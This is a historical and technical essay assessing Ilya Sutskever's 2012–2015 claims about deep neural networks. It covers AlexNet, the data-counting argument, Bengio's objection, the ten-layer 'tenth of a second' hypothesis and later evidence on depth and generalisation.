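# Ilya Sutskever's early claims about deep learning, 2012–2015, and how they turned out

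## What Sutskever claimed between 2012 and 2015, and the argument behind it

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who studied at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joined Google in 2013, and later co-founded OpenAI and became its chief scientist. Between 2012 and 2015 he argued that large neural networks with many layers, trained on large datasets, would solve problems that other methods could not. For years, neural networks had received less attention than other machine learning methods. He made the case in talks and interviews, and most fully in his January 2015 essay *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*.

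### Neural networks, and why ten layers seemed too many

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", through a series of simple arithmetic steps. Each of its units, or neurons, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and passes on the sum after a small nonlinear adjustment, such as replacing negative sums with zero. Neurons working side by side form a layer, which performs one step of parallel computation. Each layer works on the results of the one before, so a deep network performs many such steps in sequence. The weights, also called parameters, are adjustable, and changing them changes what the network computes.

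In supervised learning, people collect examples that come with the right answer (labelled data), and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights until its answers match. The usual procedure, gradient descent, starts from random weights. It measures the network's error on some examples, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these two steps many thousands of times. Backpropagation computes the changes, working from the last layer back to the first.

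Before about 2010, most researchers expected training to fail on a network of ten layers. In a 2015 interview with the podcast Talking Machines, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, Sutskever recalled that around 2006 people believed networks with ten hidden layers (those between input and output) "simply cannot be trained". They had practical grounds for this, because researchers who trained such networks from random weights got no sensible results. In theory, too, training could fail. A network's error, plotted against its weights, has many valleys, and a procedure that only moves downhill is not guaranteed to reach a deep one. In the worst case, finding the best weights is intractable even for a network with three hidden neurons.

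In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues worked around the difficulty of training deep networks by training them one layer at a time and only then adjusting the whole network. The method worked, but it also made gradient descent seem unable to train them on its own.

### How Sutskever changed his mind

James Martens, also at Toronto, produced the result that influenced Sutskever. In *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, Martens (2010) trained deep networks from random weights, all layers at once. He blamed the earlier failures on the shape of the error landscape, which can be like a long, narrow valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Gradient descent uses only the slope, so with large steps it bounces between the walls, and with small ones it moves along the floor so slowly that it seems to have stopped.

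An optimizer can fix this by taking account of curvature, meaning how fast the slope itself changes. Newton's method divides the slope in each direction by the curvature, which gives short steps across the valley and long ones down it. But for a network with N parameters, the table of curvatures (the Hessian) has N × N entries, far too many to store. Martens's optimizer works without storing the table. It computes only the product of the table with one direction at a time, which takes about as much computation as an extra gradient, and uses a modest number of these products to find a good step.

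Martens tested the method on autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. His autoencoders had seven or eleven hidden layers, so the "ten-layer network" of Sutskever's later accounts is a round number. On a dataset of drawn curves, the reconstruction error on new images fell to 0.20, against 0.82 for layer-by-layer training. Martens had overcome the difficulty of fitting the training data, but a better fit did not always improve results on new images. On handwritten digits, the method's error was much lower on the training images (1.64 against 2.31) but no lower on new ones (2.78 against 2.72).

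In *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Sutskever told Beyer (2015) that working on the optimizer with Martens taught him that training a very large, deep network on a lot of data would almost necessarily succeed.

Researchers then found that deep networks could do without the elaborate optimizer if their random starting weights were the right size. Glorot and Bengio explained why in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010). At the start of training, each layer multiplies the variance of its input signal by roughly n × Var(W), where n is the number of neurons in a layer and Var(W) is the variance of the starting weights. The usual way of setting the weights made that factor one third, so ten layers left about 1/59,000 of the original variance, and the error signal travelling backwards shrank in the same way. They proposed setting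 Var(W) to 2 divided by the total number of neurons in the two layers that the weights connect, which keeps the factor close to one.

In *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (2013), Sutskever, Martens and colleagues showed how strongly training could depend on the scale of the starting weights. With well-chosen weights, an autoencoder reached a training error of 0.074. Doubling the weights raised the error only to 0.083, but halving them raised it to 16, meaning the network learned effectively nothing.

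Sutskever later attributed researchers' years of embarrassing failure to a single cause, small random starting weights. His earlier work points to other causes as well. The same 2013 experiments also needed momentum, a technique that lets the updates build up speed in directions that keep reducing the error; without it the best error was 0.48. In his doctoral thesis, *Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, he wrote that earlier attempts on a related kind of network had failed "partly due to flaws in the random initialization". Glorot and Bengio also found problems with the nonlinear function that many networks used. The starting weights were therefore probably the largest single cause, but not the only one. Sutskever conceded on Talking Machines that even this knowledge would not have been enough in the 1990s, because researchers also lacked the data and the computers.

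### The argument in three steps

The essay begins from two requirements. A model must be powerful enough to solve the problem, and it must be trainable.

**The existence claim**, which covers the first requirement, is that for a very wide range of problems, some setting of a large deep network's parameters solves the problem. Sutskever gave several reasons for it. A single neuron can compute a logical "and" or "or", so layers of neurons form a circuit. A circuit with one layer per time step can carry out any algorithm, so more layers allow longer algorithms. Neurons are also more efficient than ordinary logic gates. A network with two hidden layers and a modest number of neurons can sort a list of N numbers, each N bits long. This result shocked him so much that he trained a small network to sort ten six-bit numbers. In his best-known argument, he compared the speed of human neurons with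 the speed of human perception, and he called the conclusion a plausible hypothesis and "not scientific fact".

A network with a single hidden layer can represent any function if it has one neuron for every possible input, but no computer could hold a network that large. Sutskever claimed that a "large but not huge" deep network is enough, and that the hardware of 2015 could often train one.

**The learning claim**, which covers the second requirement, is that gradient descent will find such a setting of the network's weights if given enough labelled data. Sutskever called this the main pillar of deep learning and admitted that he had no proof. On the podcast Talking Machines, he said that neural networks' ability to represent solutions is not magical, but that training them is "quite magical". He guessed that a network first picks up the most blatant correlations between input and output,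 builds neurons to detect them, and can then pick up subtler ones.

He had also found a case where this fails. The parity problem asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. No single bit gives any information about the answer, so there is no easy correlation for training to start from. He got networks to learn parity for 25 and 29 bits, but never for 31. A small network can represent parity exactly, so the existence claim holds for this task even though the learning claim did not, at least in his experiments.

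Sutskever used a result from Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning to estimate how much training data is enough. If a model can take only K different forms, its error on the training examples will be close to its error on new ones once the number of examples exceeds the logarithm of K by a small constant factor. A network with N parameters of 32 bits each can take at most 2^(32N) forms, and the logarithm of that is 32N. About 32 million examples would therefore be enough for a network with a million parameters, or about 4 million if only four bits of each parameter matter. This much data is sufficient, but Sutskever went on to treat it as roughly the amount required, which does not follow.

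The third step combines the two claims to conclude that training a large deep network on a large labelled dataset will solve the problem, or nearly solve it. Sutskever went through this step very quickly in the interview with Beyer. He said that whether the model can represent a good solution was "the primary question", and that if it can, the rest is a matter of getting the data and training. This leaves out whether training will find that solution. A network can represent parity, for example, but training often fails to learn it.

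### What he said, and when

The entry for 2012 is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Sutskever built with Alex Krizhevsky and Hinton. It won that year's main competition.

- **Probably late 2013, a public talk.** Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* reported that Sutskever and his Google colleague Jeff Dean were confident that large ten-layer networks "could equal humans at (any) perception task" that takes 0.1 second, assuming enough training data. The post carries no date. It describes a method of matching English and Spanish words that Google researchers released in September 2013, and it treats ten layers as the normal depth, which was out of date for image recognition by the end of 2014.
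- **December 2014, the NIPS conference.** Sutskever presented a translation network. In the accompanying paper, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, wrote that deep networks "work well whenever large labeled training sets are available". The talk is the source of his boldest claim, "success is guaranteed". The phrase also appears, with conditions attached, in lecture slides credited to him that Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018), in *Success is the only possible outcome*, adapted for a Toronto course.
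- **8 January 2015, the essay.** This is the date that Sutskever gives in the text. It ran as a guest post on the blog of Yisong Yue, a professor at Caltech, as *Ilya Sutskever's reveals net training secrets on Ysong Yue's blog!* (2015) noted that March, and it was public by 15 January, when ArnoldIT's *Deep Learning in 4000 Words* (2015) recommended it. On whether training will solve the problem, he wrote: "it probably will, if our neural network is large and deep."
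- **2015, Talking Machines.** Of a deep network: "It's very hard to imagine what kind of things it cannot do."
- **2015, MIT Technology Review.** Simonite, in *Ilya Sutskever, 29*, quoted him on translation by neural network, which "should beat existing translation technology by a good margin".
- **19 August 2015, O'Reilly.** To Beyer, on training a very large and deep network on a lot of data: "you will almost necessarily succeed".

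"Probably", "almost necessarily" and "guaranteed" are different strengths of claim, and he used all three within nine months. The written version is the mildest.

### Bengio's objection

Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and another pioneer of the field, replied in the comments under the essay. He liked it but argued that its reasons would apply just as well to kernel machines, a rival method that judges a new case by its similarity to stored examples. He thought the essay left out the main point, that deep networks generalise better to cases unlike those they trained on.

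He explained this by arguing that the world has a structure deep networks are suited to pick up. Photographs of people, for example, vary in nearly independent factors such as age, hair colour and whether the person wears glasses. A network can learn a detector for each factor without seeing every combination. With twenty yes-or-no factors, there are about a million combinations but only twenty detectors to learn. A method that relies on similarity to stored examples may need examples of a large share of those combinations.

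Sutskever answered that kernel machines do not meet his first requirement. A kernel machine of reasonable size is about as weak as a shallow network, because neither can carry out a computation of many steps. He also used "generalisation" more narrowly, to mean a small gap between training error and test error. Generalisation in that sense is easy to get by having more examples than parameters, and the hard part is achieving a low training error. He said he did not know why the problems people care about should suit deep networks, and offered two guesses that he labelled idle speculation. Bengio replied that Sutskever's use of "powerful" already included what Bengio meant by a better starting assumption about the world. Sutskever then agreed with nearly everything Bengio had said, adding only that independent factors were unlikely to be the whole story.

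Sutskever and Bengio ended closer to agreement than they began, but Bengio had found a real gap in Sutskever's account of generalisation, which rested on counting parameters. Sutskever later gave up much of that account, though his practical advice held up better. In 2020, in the *Ilya Sutskever* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called the theory "very incomplete" because networks can do well on new cases even with fewer examples than parameters.

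### How to score the claims

None of these statements included a probability, and almost none included a deadline, so they can't be scored like weather forecasts. They can still be assessed by their exact wording, the conditions attached, and what would have counted against each claim.

One trained network that does the task confirms the existence claim, but a network that fails is only weak evidence against it, because the right weights may exist even if training didn't find them, as with parity. The claim could be proved wrong only because Sutskever tied it to sizes: ten layers in the talk, ten to twenty in the essay, and never an exponential number of neurons. If success had required a thousand layers, his claim would have been wrong.

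The learning claim would be damaged if large, well-tuned networks stalled on a practical problem with plentiful labelled data while another method did well. Any failure can be explained away by saying the network wasn't "large enough", so it is fair to test the claim on networks that people could build in the following years. The translation forecast needs the least interpretation, because existing systems were the standard to beat.

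Labelled data was also a deliberate condition of his claim. In the essay he called learning without labels "completely mysterious", and that August he told Beyer that it had not yet made a profound difference in any important application. Later successes from unlabelled data therefore do not straightforwardly confirm what he said in 2015, even if they fit its spirit.

This report gives later recollections less weight than statements from the time. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Sutskever said that when he saw Martens's result in 2010, he thought "this is it", and that his main remaining doubt was whether there would be enough computing power. That may well be accurate, and it agrees with what he told Beyer in 2015. But he gave both accounts after AlexNet had won, when it was easy to remember having been more certain than he was.

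## The 2012 bet on AlexNet

In 2011 Sutskever persuaded Alex Krizhevsky, a fellow graduate student in Toronto, to train a large neural network on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs far bigger than any before it. He bet that a deep network trained on enough examples would identify objects in photographs better than systems vision researchers had designed by hand. Most of those researchers expected otherwise. Around that time a leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of such networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

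### Who did what

Krizhevsky built most of AlexNet. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), he had already written software for training networks on GPUs, graphics chips that carry out many multiplications at once. He extended it to use several GPUs, ran it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent a year adjusting and retraining the network. Hinton, who supervised, later told Hsu, "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work", and added that he himself got the Nobel Prize.

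In Sana's interview *Rethinking AI's power and limits*, Hinton recalled that Sutskever was always preaching that a bigger network would work better. Hinton had thought this "a bit of a copout" because progress would need new ideas too, but he now considers Sutskever "basically right". New ideas helped, he said, but the scale of the data and the computation mattered more. He added that they had expected computers to become perhaps 100 times faster and had no idea the figure would be more like a billion.

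The bet also depended on ImageNet, a dataset built elsewhere. Fei-Fei Li, now a professor at Stanford, began planning it in 2006, against conventional wisdom, and aimed to collect pictures for every noun in English. Her team gathered images from the web and paid online workers to label them. By 2009 the dataset was several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier one, and it grew to 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. In 2010 Li started an annual competition on a subset with 1,000 categories and 1.2 million training images. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. After two years the best systems were improving only slightly.

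Training a convolutional network (the type described below) on GPUs was also not new. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland won four image-recognition contests with one, now known as DanNet. Those contests used much smaller datasets, and the results did not change most vision researchers' minds. Sutskever's contribution was choosing a much larger problem.

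### How the network works

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2012 conference paper that a journal reprinted in 2017 with a new prologue and epilogue. The network takes a patch of a photograph, 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and outputs 1,000 probabilities, one for each category.

The network starts with five convolutional layers. Each neuron in these layers takes input only from a small square of the layer below, and a group of neurons applies the same weights at different positions. Each group can therefore detect one pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, anywhere in the picture. The first layer has 96 groups, each with an 11-by-11 grid of weights for each of the three colours, so its 290,400 neurons share 34,848 weights. After three of the five layers, a pooling step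 shrinks the grid of responses by keeping only the strongest one in each small neighbourhood.

Three fully connected layers follow, in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before it. The first two have 4,096 neurons each and the last has 1,000, one per category. About 38 million of the network's 60 million parameters are in the first of these three layers. The convolutional layers each have no more than 1% of the parameters, but they were still needed. Removing any one of the middle layers made the network's first guess wrong on about 2% more of the images. This directly supports Sutskever's emphasis on depth, at least at eight layers.

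Two choices made training fast enough to be practical. First, the neurons replaced negative sums with zero and left positive ones unchanged. The usual S-shaped function flattens out for large sums, which slows gradient descent. In a test on a smaller network, the new neurons reached the same training error six times faster. Second, the team split the network across two GPUs because it did not fit in one card's three gigabytes of memory, and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days for 90 passes through the 1.2 million images.

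Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task of recognising objects, so the model needed "lots of prior knowledge". Convolution supplied some of it by building in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image. The AlexNet paper therefore supports Bengio's later objection to Sutskever's essay, that power alone does not explain good results on new cases.

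### The contest result

The Toronto team won the 2012 competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had been pre-trained on the full ImageNet collection.

| System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Runner-up, an average of several classifiers | 26.2% |
| One network | 18.2% |
| One network, with an extra layer, first trained on all 15 million images | 16.6% |
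| Average of five networks without the extra images | 16.4% |
| Average of those five and two trained on the extra images (the winning entry) | 15.3% |

AlexNet won the contest by eleven percentage points. About three of those points came from averaging the predictions of several networks and training on extra data. A single network trained only on the contest's images would still have won by eight points.

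### Fifty parameters for every image

AlexNet had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images, or 50 parameters per image. According to Gradient Flow, in a talk he probably gave in late 2013, Sutskever advised using roughly as many training cases as parameters. AlexNet had already won the 2012 ImageNet competition with one-fiftieth of the images that this advice called for.

The rule came from the counting argument in his essay. For one fixed setting of the weights, the chance that its error on n random examples differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), which shrinks very fast as n grows. With K possible settings, the chance that at least one has a gap that large is at most K times as high, which leads to the essay's figure of 32 examples per parameter. AlexNet would require 1.9 billion images by this rule. Even counting only four useful bits per parameter,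 it would require 240 million, or 200 times what the team had.

The theorem gives an amount of data that is enough to prevent overfitting (doing well on the training examples and badly on new ones). Less may also be enough, so AlexNet's success with less data does not contradict it. But Sutskever also used the theorem to explain why the networks of the 1980s failed. He wrote that they were bound to fail because no dataset had enough information to constrain their parameters, and by that reasoning AlexNet should have failed too.

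AlexNet came close to overfitting badly. By the paper's count, choosing one label out of 1,000 conveys about ten bits, so the training labels supplied 12 million bits for 60 million parameters. The team used two main remedies. The first was to train on random patches of each photograph and their mirror images, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, and to vary the colours slightly. The second was dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in two of the fully connected layers each time the network sees a training image, so that no neuron can rely on particular others. The network overfitted substantially when either remedy was removed, and without the altered images the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

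Making 2,048 versions of each of 1.2 million photographs gives 2.5 billion examples, more than the 1.9 billion that the counting argument requires. But the argument assumes that the examples are independent, and two patches of the same photograph are nearly identical. Sutskever said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020 that he had expected altered images to solve the problem. He was right, but his theory did not explain why they were enough.

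By then he had called the theory "very incomplete" and had helped to show one gap in it. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, including Sutskever, trained image networks of many sizes on a small dataset with 15% of the labels deliberately made wrong. As the networks grew, the error on new images first fell, then rose to a peak, then fell again. The peak came when a network was just large enough to fit all its training examples. Their explanation is that a network of this size has in effect only one way to fit the data, and forcing it to fit the wrong labels too ruins the rest of what it has learned. A much larger network can fit the data in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find one that absorbs the wrong labels without much harm. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) draws the practical lesson that overfitting does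 little damage if one goes "all in".

Near the double descent peak, more data can hurt. Some translation networks did worse when trained on 4.5 times as many sentences, because the larger dataset moved the peak to their size. This is probably a minor exception to Sutskever's advice. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the peak should not appear when researchers use standard precautions such as stopping training early, and it generally does not appear in studies of how large language and vision models improve with size. Double descent is a poor explanation of AlexNet's success, since AlexNet had far more parameters than training images and still needed protection from overfitting.

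A better repair of the counting argument keeps the theorem and changes what it counts. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives each possible network h a weight P(h) in advance, with simpler networks getting more. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new cases then exceeds the training error by no more than

√[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n].

If all K networks get equal weight, log 1/P(h) equals log K, and the formula reduces to Sutskever's count. For AlexNet, it then allows a gap of over 2,000 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. But if simpler networks get more weight, log 1/P(h) depends on how small a file the trained network can be compressed into, regardless of how many parameters it started with. On this account, Sutskever had the right theorem but should have applied it to the network's compressed size instead of the number of possible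 networks. Researchers have used compressed size to obtain useful guarantees for models with billions of parameters.

### Faster GPUs and bigger datasets

In the 2012 paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". In their 2017 epilogue, they reported that error had fallen by a further factor of three by 2015. The winner of the last ImageNet competition, in 2017, had a top-5 error of 2.3%.

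The contest's training set, however, stayed at 1.2 million images throughout. The epilogue credits better hardware, more layers and "a host of technical advances", and doesn't mention bigger datasets. Networks even moved further from the rule about parameters. VGG16, a later and deeper network than AlexNet, had 138 million parameters, or about 115 per training image. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that VGG16's first guess was right for 71% of images, compared with 58% for AlexNet.

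Larger image collections did help, but the early evidence for them is modest. In the team's experiment, training on more than twelve times as many images, with one more layer, cut a single network's error from 18.2% to 16.6%. Averaging five networks without either change cut it slightly more. The extra images covered thousands of categories outside the contest, so the result probably understates the value of more data on the same task. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) judged that with massive datasets, researchers were still far from the point where larger models stop helping.

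The forecast went wrong in the word "simply," because progress also came from better methods. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, entirely through better methods. Over the same period, Moore's law (the regular improvement in chips) would have cut the cost of a given amount of computation by a factor of 11. The figure of 44 slightly overstates the gain, because AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If the team had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold, still larger than the gain from hardware.

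Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated how much better methods, more computation and more data had each contributed to progress on ImageNet. They fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results and divided the credit using Shapley values, which average the gain from adding each ingredient over every possible order of adding them. They found better methods roughly as important as more computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives their ranges as 25–70% for methods, 30–55% for computation and 10–30% for data. These ranges are wide, and so is the uncertainty in their estimate that better methods halve the computation needed every nine months (the 95% interval is 4 to 25 months). Still, the results make it hard to credit scale alone.

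Most of the better methods got more out of the same computation, so their gains multiplied with those from faster chips. Sutskever was still right that bigger networks would keep improving. But in vision, Hinton's earlier view that new ideas would also be needed holds up better than his later concession suggests.

### How much Sutskever foresaw

Most accounts of Sutskever's confidence in 2011 and 2012 date from 2015 or later. The earliest in his own words is his August 2015 interview with Beyer. He said he had believed that a network of 10 or 15 layers could basically solve vision, and that he had worked with Krizhevsky to demonstrate it. Hsu's 2025 history says Sutskever expected performance to grow with the amount of data. The University of Toronto's *Neural network behind Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize to be preserved* gives the same account, but it draws on the museum's material, so it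 adds little independent support.

The documents from 2012 are more restrained. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) wrote "More data = good" and, a few pages later, "It overfits a lot" in slides that have the same title as the paper and predate the December conference. The slides were probably for Krizhevsky's presentation in Florence that October, after the contest. An abstract by Krizhevsky and colleagues on the December conference's website may be older. It reports a top-5 error of 18.9% on the 2010 test images, compared with 17.0% in the finished paper, and doesn't mention the 2012 contest. If it predates the contest, the team already knew that their network was well ahead of the best published result, 25.7%. The risky decision was the one in 2011, and no written forecast from that year is known.

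The best evidence that Sutskever believed in the project early is that he talked Krizhevsky into it. Hinton's recollection supports this, and it carries some weight because Hinton was admitting he had been wrong. Neither shows how certain Sutskever was. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that success had required "conviction" as well as data and computing power. But he also called the doubters "pretty rational", because neural networks were not yet the best method for almost anything.

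The team trained AlexNet only on labelled images, but wrote in 2012 that they expected that training it on unlabelled images first would help. Three years later, Sutskever told Beyer that such training had not yet helped much.

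## The claim that a ten-layer network can match what people do in a tenth of a second

AlexNet had eight layers, and Sutskever believed that about ten would be enough for anything people perceive at a glance. He based this on the speed of the brain. The slide that Guerzhoy and Zhang adapted for their Toronto course, titled "The Deep Learning Hypothesis", states that a big ten-layer network can do anything a human can do in 0.1 seconds.

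### The arithmetic

Neurons signal to each other by firing, or sending a short electrical pulse. Sutskever assumed that a neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so it can fire ten times in 0.1 seconds. Each neuron must wait for pulses from others before responding, so the brain can take only about ten steps in sequence in that time, however many neurons work side by side. Each layer of an artificial network also performs one such step, so ten layers should be enough.

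Sutskever conceded that the network might have to be huge, but argued that it need not be exponentially large, because the brain is not. He went further and concluded that if even one person in the world has learned to do some highly complex task in a fraction of a second, a large deep network with the right weights could do it too.

Sutskever acknowledged that real neurons may be much more powerful than artificial ones, which would weaken his argument, though he added that they may also be much less powerful. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises him for assuming in a 2024 talk that the two kinds are equivalent, but in 2015 he treated the question as open.

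Ten is only a rough estimate of the number of steps. The arithmetic uses a neuron's top firing rate, but the number of steps depends on how soon the next neuron responds, which can be in less than 10 milliseconds. People also need longer than 0.1 seconds to recognise an object. *Rapid Visual Categorization is not Guided by Early Salience-Based Selection* (Tsotsos, Kotseruba and Wloka, 2019) describes the classic experiment, in which Simon Thorpe and colleagues showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked whether they contained an animal. People were right 94% of the time. Their brain activity for "yes" and "no" began to differ after 150 milliseconds, which allows 15 steps at Sutskever's rate of one every 10 milliseconds.

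A tenth of a second is a better figure for how long people need to see an image than for how long they take to process it, because the brain keeps working after the image has gone. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), people who saw an image for 100 milliseconds scored 92% as well as they did with two seconds.

Ten layers was also what researchers could train. Gradient Flow reported that eight to ten layers worked well in practice, with little theory to explain why. In his January 2015 essay, Sutskever said that a giant 50-layer network could "clearly" reach human level at recognising objects.

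### An argument from the 1980s

Sutskever told Beyer that the argument was old and that he had seen a paper on it from the early 1980s. He didn't name the paper, but it may have been Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard's 1982 article on connectionist models, which are built from many simple connected units.

Feldman, Fanty and colleagues set out this argument as the "hundred-step rule" in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987). People can name a picture in about half a second, and a neuron takes a few milliseconds per step, so the brain needs only about a hundred steps. The best AI programs of the time needed millions. At the brain's rate, 0.1 seconds would allow about 20 steps, twice the ten in Sutskever's claim. Thorpe and Michel Imbert later estimated at least ten layers, each taking about 10 milliseconds, which is closer to his version.

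Feldman and colleagues also used the brain's size as a constraint. The eye sends signals from about a million cells, so having a separate unit for every possible line between two of them would require about 500 billion units, but the brain has only about 100 billion neurons.

They used both limits to rule out models of the mind that need too many steps or too many units. Sutskever used the same facts to argue that a network of a given depth would succeed, which is a riskier inference. Even if the brain needs only ten steps, a network whose steps are simpler may need more. The philosopher Ron Mallon makes this objection in his lecture notes, pointing out that printing a document is one step for the person who presses the button and many for the computer. Chater and Oaksford quote a different reply from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who thought the hundred-step rule excluded only an absurd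 view of how the brain carries out its computations.

Sutskever's version of the argument also relied more on learning. Feldman and colleagues designed their networks by hand and used learning to improve them, while Sutskever expected training to find all the weights.

### A network that played Go at a glance

In December 2014 Sutskever and three colleagues released a study that comes close to testing the expert version of the claim, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang et al., 2015). They trained a 12-layer network to predict the next move in games between skilled players of the board game Go. The strongest Go programs of the time chose moves by search, simulating thousands of ways the game might continue. The network did no search and gave every possible move in a position a probability in a single pass.

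They trained it on 27.4 million positions and tested it on 2 million others. Its first choice matched the expert's move 55% of the time. Aja Huang, one of the authors and a 6-dan player (a strong amateur rank), scored 52% on a sample of positions, give or take about six points. They also trained shallower networks and had each one play GnuGo, a traditional search program.

| Network | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GnuGo |
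|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, narrow | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, wide | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers | 55.2% | 97.2% |

The ten-layer network did nearly as well as the 12-layer one and much better than the three-layer one, which supports Sutskever's belief that a modest number of steps can capture a great deal of expertise. His rule about data also fits these networks better than it fits AlexNet. The 12-layer network had 2.3 million parameters, about one for every 12 training positions, and the ten-layer network did almost as well on new positions as on those it had trained on.

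Maddison and colleagues said they tried deep networks on Go because such networks had succeeded in image recognition. They did not design the study to test the Deep Learning Hypothesis, and they didn't limit Huang to a tenth of a second. The network also had some help from facts worked out in advance and included in its input, such as whether a move would win a ladder (a long forced chase across the board). The researchers judged that the results would have been similar without this help.

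A single pass through the network also had clear limits. The search program Pachi beat the network in 89% of games when it simulated 100,000 continuations per move. When the team added a search of that size to the network, the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games.

### How many layers it takes

The usual human benchmark on ImageNet, a top-5 error of 5.1%, comes mainly from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who practised first and then spent about a minute on each image. Networks have beaten this figure, but the comparison is a poor test of a claim about what people can do in a tenth of a second.

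In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft beat the human figure with ResNet, a 152-layer network. That many layers were not necessary, so the result is weaker evidence against the number ten than it seems. Earlier that year, the same group had narrowly passed the human figure with networks of about 20 layers. A 50-layer version of ResNet also came close to the human figure, much as Sutskever had predicted in January.

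Later networks needed even fewer layers. In 2021, Ankit Goyal and colleagues reported in *Non-deep Networks* that a 12-layer network's top-ranked label was correct for more than 80% of ImageNet images, compared with 58% for AlexNet. They made up for the small depth with width, by running several branches side by side. This is good evidence that about ten layers can be enough for recognising objects, although reaching that accuracy took better methods than researchers had in 2014.

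Research on the brain is less favourable to the claim. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict accurately when the neuron would fire. If each of the brain's ten steps takes that many layers, an exact imitation needs 50 to 80. But recognising a cat probably doesn't require copying every detail of every neuron, so this figure is more a cautious upper estimate than a requirement.

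Signals in the brain also travel in loops. *Searching for memories, Sudoku, implicit check-bits* describes Edmund Rolls's argument that the 150 milliseconds people take to recognise a familiar face leaves time for feedback within each visual area but not between areas. In 2019 Kohitij Kar and colleagues found evidence that feedback matters even in quick recognition. They showed monkeys images for a tenth of a second, and the monkeys' neurons took about 30 milliseconds longer to identify the object in images that artificial networks got wrong than in other images. Kar and colleagues attributed the delay to feedback.

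Sutskever's limit of ten firings still holds when the brain uses feedback. Each pass a signal makes round a loop counts towards the ten, and an artificial network can carry out the same computation with extra layers. Feedback makes the comparison less direct, though, because the brain reuses the same neurons on each pass.

Some direct evidence supports treating layers as steps in time. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) compared a network's layers with brain signals from 15 people looking at objects. Deeper layers tended to match later signals, but the correlation was modest, at 0.35. Overall, the evidence fits a limit of a few dozen layers better than a limit of exactly ten.

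### Whether trained networks see what people see at a glance

Sutskever and Dean had spoken of any perception task that takes 0.1 seconds, which covers much more than naming objects. One of the fairest tests is a 2023 study by David Mayo and colleagues, which measured how long people had to see each image before they could reliably name the object in it. Networks did best on the images that people recognised fastest and worse on those that took longer, roughly as the speed argument predicts. But some images take people much longer than a glance. According to *What takes the brain so long* (2020), recognition of "minimal images", which are crops so small that people can barely identify them, keeps improving as viewing time increases to seconds.

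Sutskever had helped find strong evidence against the broad claim before he made most of these statements. In 2013 he, Christian Szegedy and others showed that a change to a photograph too small for people to notice could make a network name the wrong object. Other networks often misclassified the altered images too, including some trained on different data. People still recognize the object at a glance, so these networks could not do everything people do in a tenth of a second.

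This finding weakens the learning claim, because gradient descent had found weights that worked on ordinary photographs but failed on nearly identical ones. As with parity, it does not refute the existence claim, since other weights might have resisted the changes. Refuting that claim would take a proof that no ten-layer network of practical size can do the task. Sutskever argued that the human brain is evidence that a solution exists, but the strength of that evidence depends on how similar artificial neurons are to real ones.

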